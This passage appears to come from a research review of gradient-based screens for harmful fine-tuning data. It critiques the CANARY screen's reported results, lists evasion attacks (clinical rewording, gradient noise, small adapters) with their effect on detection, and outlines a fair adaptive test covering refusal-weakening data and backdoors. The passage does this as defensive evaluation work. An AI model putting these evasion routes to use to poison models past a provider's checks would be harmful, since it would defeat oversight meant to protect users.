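The abstract overstates the results by reporting the perfect score for four model families. With 5% harmful data, three of the four scored at least 0.95, and SmolLM2-1.7B scored only about 0.82. The gap between contaminated and clean models was nearly the same with 1% harmful data (3.28 standard deviations) as with 20% (3.67), which is odd because one would expect a measure of harmful learning to grow with the amount of harmful data. A provider would also need clean fine-tunes on similar data for comparison, which it would rarely have for a specialised customer.

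CANARY was tested against three attacks intended to evade it. Rewriting the harmful answers in a clinical style left the AUC at 1.000. Adding noise to the parameter updates lowered the AUC to between 0.95 and 0.98, though a customer who only uploads data could not add such noise. Training through a very small adapter lowered the AUC to between 0.82 and 0.86.

Lee and colleagues easily removed refusals with a small adapter and a few harmful examples, which casts doubt on Parekh's claim that a small adapter is self-defeating because it also limits how much harm an attacker can plant. Services often train adapters, and Google lets customers choose the size, so the weakest result may be closest to commercial practice. None of the three attackers searched for data that would keep the score low.

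### What a fair test of a gradient screen would contain

No test in this section applies a gradient screen to a language model's fine-tuning data when the attacker has freely optimised that data against the screen's score. Designing such a test mostly means avoiding the gaps in earlier ones.

The testers would first fix everything the provider controls: the statistic, the model and layers that supply the gradients, the threshold, and what happens to flagged examples. Changing any of these after seeing the attacks would make the filter look better than it is. They would then test the filter against attackers with different amounts of information.

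| Attacker | Knows the statistic | Knows the threshold | Model available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | No | No | None |
| Customer of a closed service | Yes | No | A public substitute |
| Customer of a service with public weights | Yes | Yes | The exact model |

The unaware attacker represents customers who upload harmful data by accident. The second attacker should also get a realistic number of attempts and see the same error messages real customers get. Comparing results for the second and third attackers would show how much secrecy helps the defence.

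Each attacker must both pass the screen and make the trained model harmful. The main result should therefore be the model's behaviour after filtering and training, not the screen's recall. Hammoudeh and Lowd's adaptive test is a good example because it showed how the attack weakened as the attacker put more effort into hiding. Their graphics memory was limited, however, so testers should report how much computing power the attackers had and whether adding more was still improving the attack. People other than the screen's designers should carry out the attacks.

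The harmful uploads need to cover openly dangerous answers, harmless-looking data that weakens refusals, and backdoors with varied responses. They should range in size from 10 examples to many thousands, and from 1% to 100% harmful. The honest uploads matter just as much and should include one-word labels, long worked solutions, code, less common languages, private terminology and customer-service refusals, because each could resemble harmful data on at least one gradient statistic. Even if the filter raises no false alarms, testers need about 300 independent honest uploads to be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 1%.

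Several easy comparisons would show whether the gradients improve detection. These include removing the same number of examples at random, ranking examples by answer length or loss alone, and running a good text classifier. A classifier that misses 20% of harmful uploads and a gradient screen that misses 50% would together miss 10% if their errors were independent, but 20% if the screen caught only uploads the classifier also caught. The attackers should therefore also face both together, along with any checks the provider runs on the finished model.
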